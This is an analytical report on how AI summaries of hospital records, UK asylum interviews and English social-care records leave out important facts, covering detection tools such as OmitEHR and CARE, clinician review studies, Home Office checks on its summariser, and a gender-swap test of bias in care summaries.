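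Lin and colleagues worked with the brief hospital course, the part of a discharge summary that tells the story of the patient's stay. They collected 5,000 internal medicine admissions, with 2.9 million sentences of notes. GPT-5-mini then compared each sentence with the summary that a doctor had written for that admission, and gave it one of three labels:

- 2 if the summary stated the same fact;
- 1 if the sentence supported something in the summary but added a detail, such as a value or a date;
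- 0 if it supported nothing in the summary.

About 6% of sentences received a 2, 31% a 1 and 64% a 0. The researchers trained a smaller model to predict, from the notes alone, whether a sentence would receive a 1 or a 2. This prediction is the sentence's salience. The model uses the sentence's wording and position, the type of note, how often the sentence recurs, and the other sentences from the same admission.

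OmitEHR applies this model to a new record and keeps the K sentences with the highest salience. A language model then labels each of them 0, 1 or 2 again, this time by comparing it with the AI summary. The reported omissions are

O(B) = TopK(S; f_sal) ∩ {s ∈ S : f_cov(s, B) = 0},

where S is the set of sentences in the record, B is the AI summary, f_sal is the predicted salience and f_cov is the coverage label. In other words, OmitEHR reports a sentence if it ranks among the top K and the summary contains nothing that it supports. Lin and colleagues set K to 100.

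The formula ignores some omissions by design. A sentence labelled 1 counts as covered, so OmitEHR would not report a missing potassium reading if the summary mentioned that potassium was low. OmitEHR also checks only the top 100 sentences. In tests on 750 other admissions, the top 100 contained 52% of the sentences labelled 1 or 2. For a version trained to predict only sentences labelled 2, the top 100 contained 79% of those sentences.

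Checking a summary took under 20 seconds and cost $0.03 to $0.13, depending on the language model. A pipeline that used the same model to judge the salience of every sentence cost about six times as much. OmitEHR's cost stays about the same for longer records because the language model checks only 100 sentences.

It is less clear that OmitEHR ranks sentences better than a language model does. Its AUC for salience was 0.83, against 0.81 for GPT-5-mini, but GPT-5-mini had also supplied the labels used as correct answers. On 300 sentences labelled by clinicians, OmitEHR scored 0.82 and GPT-5-mini 0.86, but the difference was not statistically significant.

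The better evidence is a blinded review of summaries that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for 25 admissions. Two board-certified clinicians judged the ten highest-ranked omissions from each method.

| Ten candidates per summary | OmitEHR | Language-model pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by at least one clinician | 5.64 | 3.32 |
| Confirmed by both clinicians | 2.84 | 0.68 |
| Summaries with at least one omission that both confirmed | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

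OmitEHR did better by either standard, and its relative advantage was larger under the stricter one. The two methods were about equally good at choosing their first candidate, but OmitEHR did better on later ones. Both clinicians confirmed only 28% of OmitEHR's candidates, so a doctor would read ten sentences to find about three omissions that two colleagues would agree on. Clinicians usually rejected a candidate because they thought it was too unimportant to include.

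The review shows how many of the reported omissions were real, but not how many others OmitEHR missed. To find that out, clinicians would have had to read about 580 sentences per admission. The figure of 5.64 may also be somewhat high, because the software removed only exact repeats and could count the same fact twice if it was worded differently. Each candidate came with a short explanation written by a language model, which may have influenced the reviewers. The review also included no decoys to show how readily they would confirm something that wasn't an omission.

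### Omissions in the training summaries

An obvious objection to OmitEHR is that doctors' own summaries also omit facts. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a companion to their audit of AI scribes, compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the consultations. By its strict standard, every note had at least one material discrepancy. The averages were 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other, and more than half of the discrepancies in the first collection were missing facts. Doctors may have had good reasons to leave out some of the missing facts. The notes described single consultations, not hospital stays, but there is little reason to think that doctors summarise a long stay more completely.

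How much this matters depends on whether doctors leave out different things or the same things. If nine doctors in ten mention a new blood thinner, the model learns that such sentences usually belong in a summary and ranks them highly even for patients whose own doctor would have forgotten. Occasional lapses therefore do little harm. But if only one doctor in ten mentions whether a patient can walk unaided, the model learns to rank those sentences low and will almost never report one as missing. Speech recognisers learned to omit "um" in much the same way, from human transcripts that left it out. If doctors habitually left premenstrual symptoms out of their summaries, OmitEHR would probably have missed the omission that worried the doctor in San Diego.

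The blinded review only partly resolves this objection. The clinicians judged each candidate on its merits, so the omissions they confirmed do not depend on past summaries being complete. But they saw only the candidates that the methods had ranked highly, and OmitEHR would seldom give a high rank to a fact that doctors habitually omit.

Human summaries are not always better than AI summaries. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated summaries of simulated primary care records. The AI summary scored higher in 25 of 70 cases. In some of these, the clinician's summary lacked detail or context, including one with a significant omission.

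### Setting a limit on missed omissions

*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) marks the source sentences that a summary has probably omitted. Unlike OmitEHR, it tries to guarantee a limit on how many omissions it misses, by adjusting its thresholds until the average share left unmarked stays below a chosen level. It uses a separate procedure to mark doubtful statements in the summary.

A language model, GPT-5-mini, rates each source sentence five times for importance and five times for coverage. CARE averages the ratings into two scores between 0 and 1, one for how important the sentence is and one for how likely it is to be missing from the summary. CARE shows the sentence to the reader if the first score is at least τ and the second is at least γ.

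One of the test documents was a consultation with a 58-year-old man with heart failure, for which the thresholds τ and γ were 0.15 and 0.05. The doctor's greeting scored 0 for importance and 1 for being missing, so CARE did not show it. The heart and lung examination scored 1 for importance and 0 for being missing, because the summary already included it. The doctor's remark that the patient had no vision problems after cataract surgery scored 0.5 for importance and 1 for being missing, so it passed both thresholds. CARE showed six of the 38 turns, including both omissions the researchers had labeled. Neither omission seems likely to endanger the patient.

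To choose the thresholds, Bedi and colleagues needed documents with known omissions. They had GPT-5 label every source sentence as important or not and as covered or not, using a human-written summary as a guide to importance. A true omission is a sentence that is important and not covered. The loss for one document is then

L(τ, γ) = (true omissions not shown) / (true omissions),

or 0 if the document has no true omissions. For example, missing one of 20 omissions gives a loss of 0.05, and missing the only one gives a loss of 1.

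The researchers set the limit on average loss at 15%. They ordered 441 pairs of thresholds in advance, from the most permissive, which shows the whole source, to the strictest. For each pair in turn, they calculated the average loss on the labelled documents and tested whether it was low enough to rule out a true average above 15%. They stopped at the first pair that failed and chose, from the pairs that had passed, the one that showed the fewest sentences. This procedure gives at least a 95% probability that the average loss on new documents of the same kind is no more than 15%.

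The procedure needs at least 19 labelled documents. No document can have a loss above 1, so if the true average were over 15%, more than 15% of documents would show some loss. The chance of seeing no loss in n documents would then be less than 0.85ⁿ, which first falls below 5% when n is 19.

The two thresholds have to be tested together. When Bedi and colleagues chose τ alone and then added an untested coverage threshold, the average loss rose to between 19% and 50%. When they tested both together, it was between 2% and 10% across five kinds of document.

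### What the guarantee leaves out

The 15% limit applies to the average loss over documents, and a document without omissions has a loss of zero. If 80% of summaries were complete, CARE could miss three quarters of the omissions in the rest and still meet the limit, because 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15. This did not happen in the tests, where CARE showed about 90% of omissions for every kind of document. But the guarantee would still hold if it did, and it does not apply to any particular patient or group of patients.

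The guarantee also gives every omission the same weight, whether it is a missed allergy or a missed remark about healed skin. Bedi and colleagues say that the method could weight serious omissions more heavily, but they had no clinically tested weights to use.

The guarantee also depends on GPT-5's labels. When two clinicians labelled a sample of hospital records, the average loss by their labels was about 10%, well within the limit. For consultations, it was 7% by one clinician's labels and 21% by the other's, but that sample had only 15 documents. A hospital can use its own clinicians' labels instead. It has to repeat the calibration if its documents differ from those in the tests.

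Long documents are the hardest case, because CARE has to show the reader most of the source and still usually misses something.

| Source | Sentences per document | Share of sentences shown | Documents with an omission not shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray findings | 8 | 26% | 3% |
| Consultation transcripts | 52 | 29% | 12% |
| Hospital notes, public collection | 115 | 62% | 63% |
| Biomedical research articles | 169 | 72% | 56% |
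| Hospital notes, private collection | 359 | 66% | 94% |

In the private collection, a doctor would have to read about 236 of 359 sentences to check a summary a tenth as long as the notes. About a fifth of the sentences CARE shows repeat something it has already shown. Checking this way saves only a third of the reading, so the summary would be of little use to a doctor with five minutes.

Statistical caution explains only a small part of this burden. Even with the most efficient thresholds Bedi and colleagues could find without any statistical guarantee, CARE still showed 57% of the sentences in the public hospital notes. The larger problem is that GPT-5-mini cannot reliably separate omissions from other sentences. In a sample of 16 of these records, only about 15% of the sentences were true omissions. If that sample is typical, roughly four out of five sentences that CARE shows are false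 alarms.

CARE limits the omissions it misses but not how much a doctor has to read. OmitEHR can present a list of ten sentences, but it doesn't indicate how many omissions the list leaves out. A hospital would probably find the short list easier to adopt, provided that doctors don't assume it is complete.

### How many omissions clinicians catch

Bedi and colleagues also measured how well clinicians find omissions without help. Three clinicians, all co-authors of the study, each reviewed 25 documents, a mixture of consultations and hospital records. Given the source and the AI summary, they had to highlight important source sentences that the summary lacked and then edit the summary. For 37 of the 75 reviews, chosen at random, they could also see CARE's marks.

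Without CARE, they found 50.4% of the true omissions. With CARE, the reported figure was 79.0%, and reviews took no longer, at about 11 minutes. But the study calculated coverage as

|T ∩ (Y ∪ S)| / |T|,

where T is the set of true omissions, Y is what the clinician highlighted and S is what CARE marked. Everything that CARE marked counted as found, even if the clinician ignored it. CARE's marks alone covered 56.7% of omissions, and the clinicians found another 22.3% that it had not marked.

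The clinicians' own highlights covered 60.3% of omissions with CARE and 50.4% without it, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). According to an automated check by GPT-5, editing lowered the omission rate in the finished summaries by about 12 percentage points whether or not the clinicians had seen CARE's marks. CARE showed the clinicians more omissions, but there is no sign that they added more of the missing information to the summaries.

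The unaided result is probably more important. These clinicians knew they were looking for omissions, had the source open and took more than twice as long as doctors typically spend on a whole chart, yet they missed about half of the omissions. Their individual scores were 70%, 63% and 20%, so the result depended heavily on who reviewed the summaries.

Some of the misses may have been differences of opinion. The clinicians highlighted about 33 sentences per review, but only 15% of these matched omissions in GPT-5's labels. They evidently thought many other sentences were important, and they may have seen some of the labelled omissions but considered them too minor to highlight.

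A study by Biro and colleagues avoided this difficulty by planting errors. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained either false statements or potentially harmful omissions. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to correct the errors adequately. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without any edits, and 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

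Fox and colleagues report that the doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors, and did poorly at both. Language models are much worse at detecting omissions than additions, but this result suggests that doctors may not be. The doctors were reviewing replies to patients, which are much shorter than hospital summaries, and Fox and colleagues note that they did so without the source document. In the published studies that Fox and colleagues found, human reviewers caught between about 25% and 92% of errors, with higher rates on easier tasks.

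Ontario's government relied on doctors to correct AI scribes' mistakes, and hospitals that use AI summaries generally do the same. On this evidence, doctors' reviews fix some omissions but miss a large share of them.

### Which models the studies tested

None of these studies tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026. The newer models they tested still omitted information, but the studies differ too much to show whether models are improving.

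| Study | Source | Model that wrote the summaries | How reviewers looked for omissions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahl and colleagues | Selected notes | GPT-4 (March 2023) | Doctors commented on what they noticed | 46 comments on 147 summaries |
| Williams and colleagues | One emergency note | GPT-4 (June 2023) | Two doctors checked each section | Omissions in 47% of summaries |
| Bedi and colleagues | Notes from a hospital stay | Llama 3.3 70B | Two clinicians labelled every source sentence in 16 records | About 16 omitted sentences per summary |
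| Lin and colleagues | All notes from a hospital stay | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Two clinicians judged ten candidates per method | Both confirmed at least one in 24 of 25 summaries |

The later studies report more omissions even though they use newer models, probably because the records are longer and the reviewers search more thoroughly. Reviewers who examine every sentence, or who receive a list of possible omissions, will find things that a busy doctor overlooks.

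Bedi and colleagues made the most direct comparison between newer models by repeating their tests on the public hospital notes with other models writing the summaries. To stay within the same limit on missed omissions, CARE had to show 58% of the source sentences when GPT-5 wrote the summary and 68% when Gemini 2.5 Pro did, compared with 62% for Llama. Even with GPT-5, a doctor would have had to read more than half of the record to check the summary.

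## Summaries of asylum interviews in the United Kingdom

The Home Office, the United Kingdom's interior ministry, decides whether people who claim asylum can stay as refugees. In April 2026 it gave its caseworkers an AI tool that summarises asylum interviews. Like doctors reading hospital records, caseworkers have long documents and little time. Asylum applicants never see the summaries of their interviews, so they can't point out an omission the way a patient can tell a doctor about an allergy that a summary left out.

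### The interview and the summary

To qualify as a refugee, an applicant must have a well-founded fear of persecution in their own country. The caseworker considers what the applicant said in interview alongside information about that country. People who flee often cannot bring supporting documents, so the interview may be the main evidence of what happened to them. Transcripts can run to 50 pages or more, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025).

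Small details can decide a claim. Suppose an applicant says the police arrested her in March, later says April, and explains that she converted the date wrongly from another calendar. A summary that keeps both dates but drops the explanation makes her look unreliable, although it contains nothing false. An omission can also help an applicant if the missing answer would have cast doubt on the claim.

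The Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a language model to summarise the interview transcript. The Home Office has not publicly named the model. Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, identifies it as GPT-4o in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, so the tool's results do not show how well a current model would do.

The summary is meant to remind caseworkers of a case or introduce them to it. *An inspection of asylum casework* (2026), by John Tuckett, the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, includes a July 2025 survey of 252 decision makers. About 73% said they always or often used the "interview-decide" model, in which the official who interviews the applicant also decides the claim. These officials may remember an answer that the summary leaves out, but someone who takes over a colleague's case cannot. Handovers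 are probably common, because decision makers were leaving at a rate of 42% a year.

Some facts never reach the transcript, so they are unmeasured in the sense used for MRI. Tuckett's inspectors found that interviewers had asked some applicants to limit their answers and had not properly explored important facts. More than half of the interviews in a six-month period overran the two hours the Home Office allowed, though it told the inspectors that a newer interview model allows up to three.

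### The 2024 pilot

The Home Office tested the tool in two decision-making units, for eight weeks in May and June 2024 and another eight in September and October. In the first phase, 60 caseworkers used the summaries and 15 worked without them. The second phase had 45 caseworkers with summaries and 15 without. Caseworkers recorded their own times for 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it.

Caseworkers with the tool took 23 minutes less on average to review a transcript. The Home Office reports this as a 32% saving, which implies averages of roughly 49 minutes with the tool and 72 without it. It does not say that it assigned caseworkers or cases at random, so part of the difference could be due to caseworkers' experience or to easier cases.

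Technical specialists, the senior staff who check casework, reviewed every summary before a caseworker could use it. They withdrew 9% for being inaccurate or missing information, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way. The Home Office did not publish separate figures for omissions and false statements, so the pilot's omission rate is unknown. The specialists probably overlooked some omissions. In the hospital study, clinicians who were looking for omissions with the source open still missed about half of them.

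Only 26 of the 60 caseworkers answered the survey after the first phase. 77% of them said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, and 65% wanted to keep using the tool. But only 42% (11 people) thought it gave the right amount of information, and the Home Office doesn't say whether the rest wanted more or less. It also reports that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries, which corresponds to six of the 26. Only six people answered the second survey, and the Home Office excluded their answers.

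The summaries did not show where in the transcript each fact came from. The tool's designers left out these references to keep the pilot technically simple, and some caseworkers said they saved little time as a result. References would have made it quicker to check the facts in a summary, but they would have been less help in finding omissions, because an omitted fact has no reference.

### Why decision quality appeared unchanged

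After the pilot, reviewers assessed a sample of decisions from both groups using Calibre, the Home Office's quality assurance system. A similar proportion met the standard in each group, and the Home Office concluded that the tool had not affected decision quality.

This result does not cover the withdrawn summaries, because no caseworker used them. Suppose the tool produces 1,000 summaries, 90 of them are faulty, and a third of the faulty ones would lead a caseworker to a flawed decision. The tool would cause 30 flawed decisions without screening, but none if specialists withdrew all 90 faulty summaries. The pilot therefore tested the tool together with a specialist who checked each summary, and the Home Office has not published a test of decisions made without that check.

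The pilot was also too small to rule out a modest effect from the summaries that caseworkers did use. The Home Office does not say how many decisions the reviewers assessed. Even if they had assessed all 429 logged cases and about half had met the standard, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would have been about 11 percentage points, whereas 30 extra flawed decisions in 1,000 would be a difference of only three points.

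Half is a realistic figure, since Tuckett reports that 51% of sampled decisions were satisfactory in the year from April 2024, below the Home Office's 75% target. In the year to October 2025, senior caseworkers reviewed the technical specialists' quality checks and found only 38% of the assessments on decisions satisfactory.

The Home Office also reports that reviewers did not link any of the substandard decisions to the tool. To make that link, a reviewer would have had to notice that the decision overlooked a fact, find that fact in the transcript and see that the summary omitted it. None of the 11 caseworkers interviewed after the pilot thought the summaries had influenced their decisions, but they would have struggled to judge the effect of omitting a fact they had never seen.

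### Checks since the rollout

On 24 April 2026, an MP asked what the Home Office was doing to keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. In the written answer *Asylum*, Norris (2026), the minister then responsible, said the tool had become operational on 27 April. He pointed to the caseworkers' duty to read all the evidence and to existing checks on interviews and decisions. He said the Home Office was still setting out its arrangements for evaluation and feedback, and described no step that would stop a faulty summary before a caseworker read it. In another answer published the same day, Norris said the tool was not yet operational, perhaps because officials had drafted that answer earlier.

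Specialists have since checked some summaries. The Electronic Immigration Network, an immigration law news service, gives the main figures from Open Rights Group's full report in *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* (2026). Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, adds some details from the Home Office's replies to freedom-of-information requests. Together they give these results for April to July 2026:

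| Result | Summaries | Share of the 203 checked |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the first review | 139 | 68% |
| Failed the first review | 45 | 22% |
| No reported result | 19 | 9% |
| Had a second review | 56 | 28% |
| Failed the second review | 30 | 15% |

Neither account explains what happened to the 19 summaries without a result. According to Illingworth, a summary goes to a second review if it fails the first or if a specialist flags it. If all 45 failures had a second review, 11 other summaries did too. Those 11 may have been among the 19, which would still leave eight unexplained.

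The share of summaries that failed therefore depends on how the reviews work. It is 15% if the second review overrules the first, and 22% if a failure at the first review stands. At worst, if the 19 were also faulty, it would be 32%.

Open Rights Group says the specialists checked 0.3% of all summaries, based on an estimate of 70,000 cases over the four months. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced, and the estimate may be too high. Tuckett reports that the number of people waiting for an initial decision had fallen below 50,000 by November 2025, so 70,000 summarised interviews in four months seems a lot, even with new claims arriving. The true share may be closer to 1%, which is still below the 2% of decisions that the Home Office aims to sample routinely.

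In the pilot, a specialist checked every summary before use. The change to checking only a sample matters more than the percentage. The 203 summaries, if chosen at random, are enough for a rough estimate of the failure rate, but checking them protects only the applicants whose summaries are in the sample.

Caseworkers can also report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, which Illingworth found received seven reports in four months. If caseworkers used only 10,000 summaries in that time and 15% were faulty, they reported fewer than one in 200 of the faulty ones. They may have noticed the others without reporting them. Either way, as with AI scribes in Ontario, a lack of reports is little evidence of quality.

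### Omissions on the marking form

The specialists' marking form reportedly has five criteria, including relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview. Illingworth quotes a Home Office reply from September stating that a summary fails only if specialists find it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or score its consistency at 2 or below, so a low relevance score alone does not fail it.

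Consistency and relevance are close to faithfulness and coverage, the terms used for medical summaries. The summary that dropped the applicant's explanation of her dates could pass on both, because it would be fully consistent with the transcript and the caseworker would still learn from it what the claim was about.

A specialist who noticed a serious omission might still fail the summary by marking it as unhelpful for orientation. The rule's effect therefore depends on how specialists interpret that criterion. The Home Office has not published the form. The Electronic Immigration Network reports that Open Rights Group also found the procedure for failing a summary unclear.

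The rule also affects comparisons with the pilot. Open Rights Group points out that 15% and 22% are both well above the pilot's 9%. If the 203 summaries were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the lower rate is about 11% to 20%, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference. But in the pilot, specialists withdrew summaries for missing information, which apparently cannot fail a summary on its own now, and this makes the higher failure rate more worrying. On the other hand, specialists can now fail a summary for not being useful, which was not among the published reasons for withdrawal in 2024.

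### Whether caseworkers still read the transcript

The Home Office's main defence is that the summary does not replace the transcript. Norris said that caseworkers must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding a claim, and cannot use the tool to decide it. If every caseworker reads the whole transcript carefully, an omission in the summary should do little harm.

Illingworth replies that the 23 minutes saved in the pilot came from time spent reviewing transcripts, so the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. This is a good objection, but slightly overstated. People often read a long document faster when they already know what it is about, and caseworkers in the pilot said the summary reminded them of the basis of the claim. They also still spent about 49 minutes reviewing each transcript.

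The pilot's logs recorded how many minutes caseworkers spent but not what they read, so the pilot does not show whether they read everything faster or skipped some pages. A caseworker in a hurry might read the summary and then turn to the passages that seem important. That is a sensible way to check what the summary says, but it makes an omitted fact harder to find, because nothing in the summary would prompt the caseworker to look for it.

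The inspector's findings give reason to doubt that caseworkers always have time to read the transcript in full. In his survey, 84% of decision makers said senior managers prioritised quantity over quality, and 86% disagreed that their targets were set at the right level. The Home Office had raised its productivity targets in July 2025. If managers raise targets again because the tool saves time, caseworkers will have less time to go back to the transcript. Tuckett does not say this has happened.

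The Home Office checks whether caseworkers have considered all the documents in a claim. But it can examine only a sample of decisions, and a reviewer cannot easily tell from a decision which pages the caseworker read. If a decision doesn't mention an applicant's explanation, the caseworker may have read the explanation and found it unimportant, or may never have seen it.

The promised gains in speed have not appeared in the overall figures. Open Rights Group found that the Home Office made about 42% fewer initial decisions per month after April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, according to the Electronic Immigration Network. The average time from interview to decision rose by 29%. Staff turnover or a different mix of cases could explain these changes, so they do not show that the tool slowed anyone down.

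### The legal opinion

In March 2026, before the rollout, Open Rights Group published *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a joint legal opinion it had commissioned. The opinion is lawyers' advice to a client, not a court ruling, and Open Rights Group opposes the use of AI in asylum decisions.

The lawyers base their argument on the duty to consider all the material facts of a claim. They say the summariser writes new text instead of indexing the transcript, so its summary affects which facts the caseworker sees first and may leave out crucial ones. They also criticise the pilot's 9% figure because the Home Office did not explain how it measured accuracy or whether the faults were invented content or mistakes in summarising.

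The argument about fairness concerns who gets the chance to notice a mistake. Applicants are best placed to spot an omission because they know what they said and why it mattered. Illingworth notes that they can correct the record of their interview but cannot see the summary. Open Rights Group's account of the opinion, *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful*, says that failing to tell applicants about the AI is probably unlawful because it is procedurally unfair. The opinion also raises possible breaches of data protection law, if applicants cannot correct inaccurate summaries, and of public bodies' duty to consider equality.

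Answering for the Home Office in April, Norris said that it has never given applicants details of the tools its staff use, and that adding AI has not changed this. The comparison with other office software would be fair if the summary did not influence the outcome. But if caseworkers rely on the summary in place of parts of the transcript, it begins to look like evidence the applicant has had no chance to respond to.

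The fairness argument therefore depends largely on how caseworkers use the summaries. The data protection argument may not depend on this, because a false statement about an applicant in a government file is inaccurate even if no one acts on it. This argument applies less clearly to omissions.

The lawyers also say that the Home Office appears not to have followed the government's own AI Playbook. Open Rights Group's June 2026 briefing, *AI in Asylum Decisions*, reports that the Home Office has since confirmed this. The government published the Playbook in February 2025, after the pilot but more than a year before the rollout.

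### What outsiders can check

Tuckett's report came out in June 2026, but his inspectors finished their work in December 2025, before the Home Office rolled out the summariser. Only six of the 252 decision makers in his survey had used it. The report says the effectiveness and reliability of AI in asylum casework varied, but this refers to the Home Office's other tool, which searches for information about applicants' countries. The inspectors also found that some staff had inappropriately used general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT and Copilot in interviews and decision letters. Banning the official summariser might therefore lead some caseworkers to use tools that nobody monitors.

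Other attempts to examine the summariser have produced little. In June 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which oversees freedom-of-information law, ruled in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* that the Home Office could withhold information about its evaluation of the pilots under the exemptions for policy-making and for information received in confidence. The Home Office has also refused to release the summariser's prompt, so outsiders cannot tell whether it instructed the model to keep dates, explanations for inconsistencies or reports of torture.

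Open Rights Group called in October for the Home Office to suspend both tools, commission an independent audit and ask the borders inspector to examine them. It also says that there is no quality assurance for the summaries, but this is an overstatement, since specialists checked 203 of them. According to Illingworth, the Home Office has not arranged an independent audit because the tools are still at an early stage. That reason is weaker now that the summariser is no longer in a pilot.

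If specialists scored relevance on each form, the Home Office already has an estimate of how often the summaries leave out important facts. It could publish those scores without conducting an audit or identifying any applicant.

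## Summaries of care records for women and men

A summariser can also omit more about some people than about others. Councils in England arrange long-term care for older people, such as home visits or a place in a care home, and allocate it according to need. Social workers describe those needs in records that may span decades, and language models have begun to summarise these records. If the summaries understate the needs of one group, its members may get less care than equally frail people in another group.

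*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested for gender bias in AI summaries of real care records from a London council. The London School of Economics, where Rickman works, describes it in *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* as the first study to measure gender bias in AI-generated case notes from real care records.

### Changing only the gender

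Women and men who receive care differ in their illnesses and living arrangements, so their summaries could differ simply because their records do. Rickman avoided this by copying each record, changing only the person's gender in the copy, and having the same model summarise both versions.

The council's data covered 3,046 older adults, with records from 2010 to 2020. Rickman used the "pen portraits" that social workers write when they assess someone's needs, and kept those of 200 to 500 words. Rickman excluded texts whose situation would not be comparable after the gender swap, such as those mentioning a mastectomy or domestic violence. Llama 3, one of the models under test, corrected the spelling and punctuation of each text and then wrote the swapped version. Rickman discarded any pair whose versions differed in their number of sentences or words per sentence, ignoring words such as "man"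 and "woman". This left 617 pairs, 361 from records about women and 256 from records about men.

Four models summarised every text: BART and T5, both from 2019, and Llama 3 and Gemma, small open models that Meta and Google released in 2024. Each model summarised each text six times, once under each of five length limits and once with no limit. This produced 617 × 2 × 4 × 6 = 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs.

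The standard behind the test is counterfactual fairness, which requires that

P(Ŷ_{A←a} = y | A = a, X = x) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′} = y | A = a, X = x) for every y.

A is the person's gender, X is everything else in the record and Ŷ is the output. Changing the gender from a to a′ should leave every possible output as probable as before. Language models choose their words partly at random, so even a model that meets this definition can produce two different summaries of the same text. One pair of differing summaries is therefore weak evidence of bias, so Rickman looked for patterns across all the pairs.

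Two programs rated how positive each sentence was. Rickman rejected a third program because it gave different ratings to the original texts when only the gender changed. Rickman also counted words from four lists, covering physical health, mental health, physical appearance and subjective language such as "dirty" or "rude". For comparisons of how often individual words appeared, Rickman reported a difference only if it was significant in two tests, one of them corrected for the large number of words compared.

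### Results for the four models

| Model | Physical health words, women / men | Mental health words, women / men | Individual words with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 6,735 / 6,734 | 1,608 / 1,704 | 21 |
| T5 | 5,568 / 5,640 | 1,426 / 1,379 | 2 |
| Llama 3 | 13,696 / 13,618 | 2,930 / 2,912 | 0 |
| Gemma | 14,391 / 15,065 | 3,351 / 3,623 | 34 |

Only Gemma showed a significant gender difference in either kind of health word, using 4.7% more physical health words and 8.1% more mental health words for men. Llama 3's counts for the two genders were within 1% of each other. Both rating programs also scored Gemma's summaries as more positive about women, but their scores were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.09), so the word counts are better evidence.

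In one published pair, Gemma's summary of the man's record said he went to hospital after a fall and "was treated for delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19". Its summary of the woman's record mentioned the fall and "subsequent health complications". In another pair, one summary described an 84-year-old man living alone as having a "complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". The other described a woman with the same record as "independent and able to maintain her personal care", despite limitations it did not specify.

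Rickman chose these sentences as illustrations, and a detail missing from one sentence may appear elsewhere in the same summary. The word counts cover whole summaries, and their average gap is small. Gemma wrote 3,702 summaries for each gender, so the 674 extra physical health words are about one for every five or six men. That average could come from many trivial differences or a few serious ones, and the paper does not report how many pairs had a diagnosis in only one of the two summaries.

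The individual words show a clearer pattern. Gemma used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 for women. Of its 19 uses of "disabled", 18 were about men. It used "despite" 478 times for men and 753 times for women, often in sentences about how well a woman was managing.

The word "text" showed the largest gap, with 5,042 uses in women's summaries and 2,726 in men's. Gemma often began a woman's summary with a phrase like "The text describes", while a man's summary began with the man himself. Such openings use up space, which may be one reason details went missing. This is probably not the whole explanation, because Rickman found no sign that the gender gap in the sentiment ratings depended on the length limit.

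Not every difference made men's needs clearer. Gemma also used "able" and "happy" more often for men. One summary called a man "a disabled individual", while the matching summary called the woman "a wheelchair user", which is more informative.

The older models sometimes left important details out of the man's summary. One BART summary reported that a woman with dementia needed support with all her basic care and might wander. The man's version mentioned his new friends and his singing instead. A T5 summary described a woman as dishevelled and in dirty clothes, which could be signs of neglect, but the man's version described him only as fine.

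When one summary names an illness and the other doesn't, the model either left it out of one or invented it in the other. To find out which, Rickman searched every summary for 54 medical terms and checked the matches against the original texts. The four models invented only 18 terms in total, 11 of them in summaries about women. Gemma had therefore mostly omitted women's health problems rather than invented problems for men, so a check for false statements would have missed the difference.

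### What the comparison isolates

The phrase "subsequent health complications" is not false, and a reviewer who compared that summary with the woman's record might well accept it as a reasonable choice. The reviewer would need to see the man's version to learn that the choice changed with gender.

This method avoids a problem in the studies of hospital summaries, where reviewers often disagreed about which facts were important enough to include. Rickman did not need to decide whether delirium belonged in the summary, because the answer should be the same for both versions.

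For the same reason, the comparison cannot show how much the summaries omit overall. A model that dropped the delirium from both versions would pass. Llama 3 treated women and men alike by these measures, but its summaries could still have left out a lot that a social worker needed.

A social worker using such a tool cannot make the comparison, because there is no male copy of the client. Comparing real clients would not help much, since their needs differ. Parker (2026) makes a similar point in *Scribe and prejudice?*, written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that studies the social effects of AI. Parker suggests that slight but persistent gender bias may be harder for social workers to spot than false content.

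### From wording to care

Rickman measured only the wording of summaries. Nobody in the study used one to decide how much care a person should get, so it is unknown whether the differences would have changed any decisions.

The wording of a summary could plausibly affect the decision about a person's care. Under regulations made in 2015, adults in England qualify for council support if an impairment or illness leaves them unable to achieve at least two listed everyday outcomes, and this significantly affects their wellbeing. The outcomes include keeping clean, eating properly and using local services. Gemma described one man as "unable to access the community". It described the woman with the same record as "able to manage her daily activities", despite problems with her mobility and memory. A reader looking for evidence of eligibility would find it more easily in the man's summary.

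But some of the differences are only in tone. An experienced social worker would probably take "requires assistance with daily living activities" to mean much the same as "unable to meet his needs at home". Care decisions also normally involve an assessment of the person, which could correct a misleading first impression. Rickman doubts that this would remove the effect entirely, because managers also use records to judge how urgent a case is. The risk seems greatest when someone who has never met the people involved uses their records to decide who to see first.

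### Newer models and other characteristics

The four models are now old, and no one seems to have published a rerun of the test on newer ones. Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women's health care* reports Google's response that Gemma had since reached its third generation. That is a fair reason not to apply the figures to current models, but it doesn't show that the newer versions are free of the problem. The study also doesn't show that any council used Gemma.

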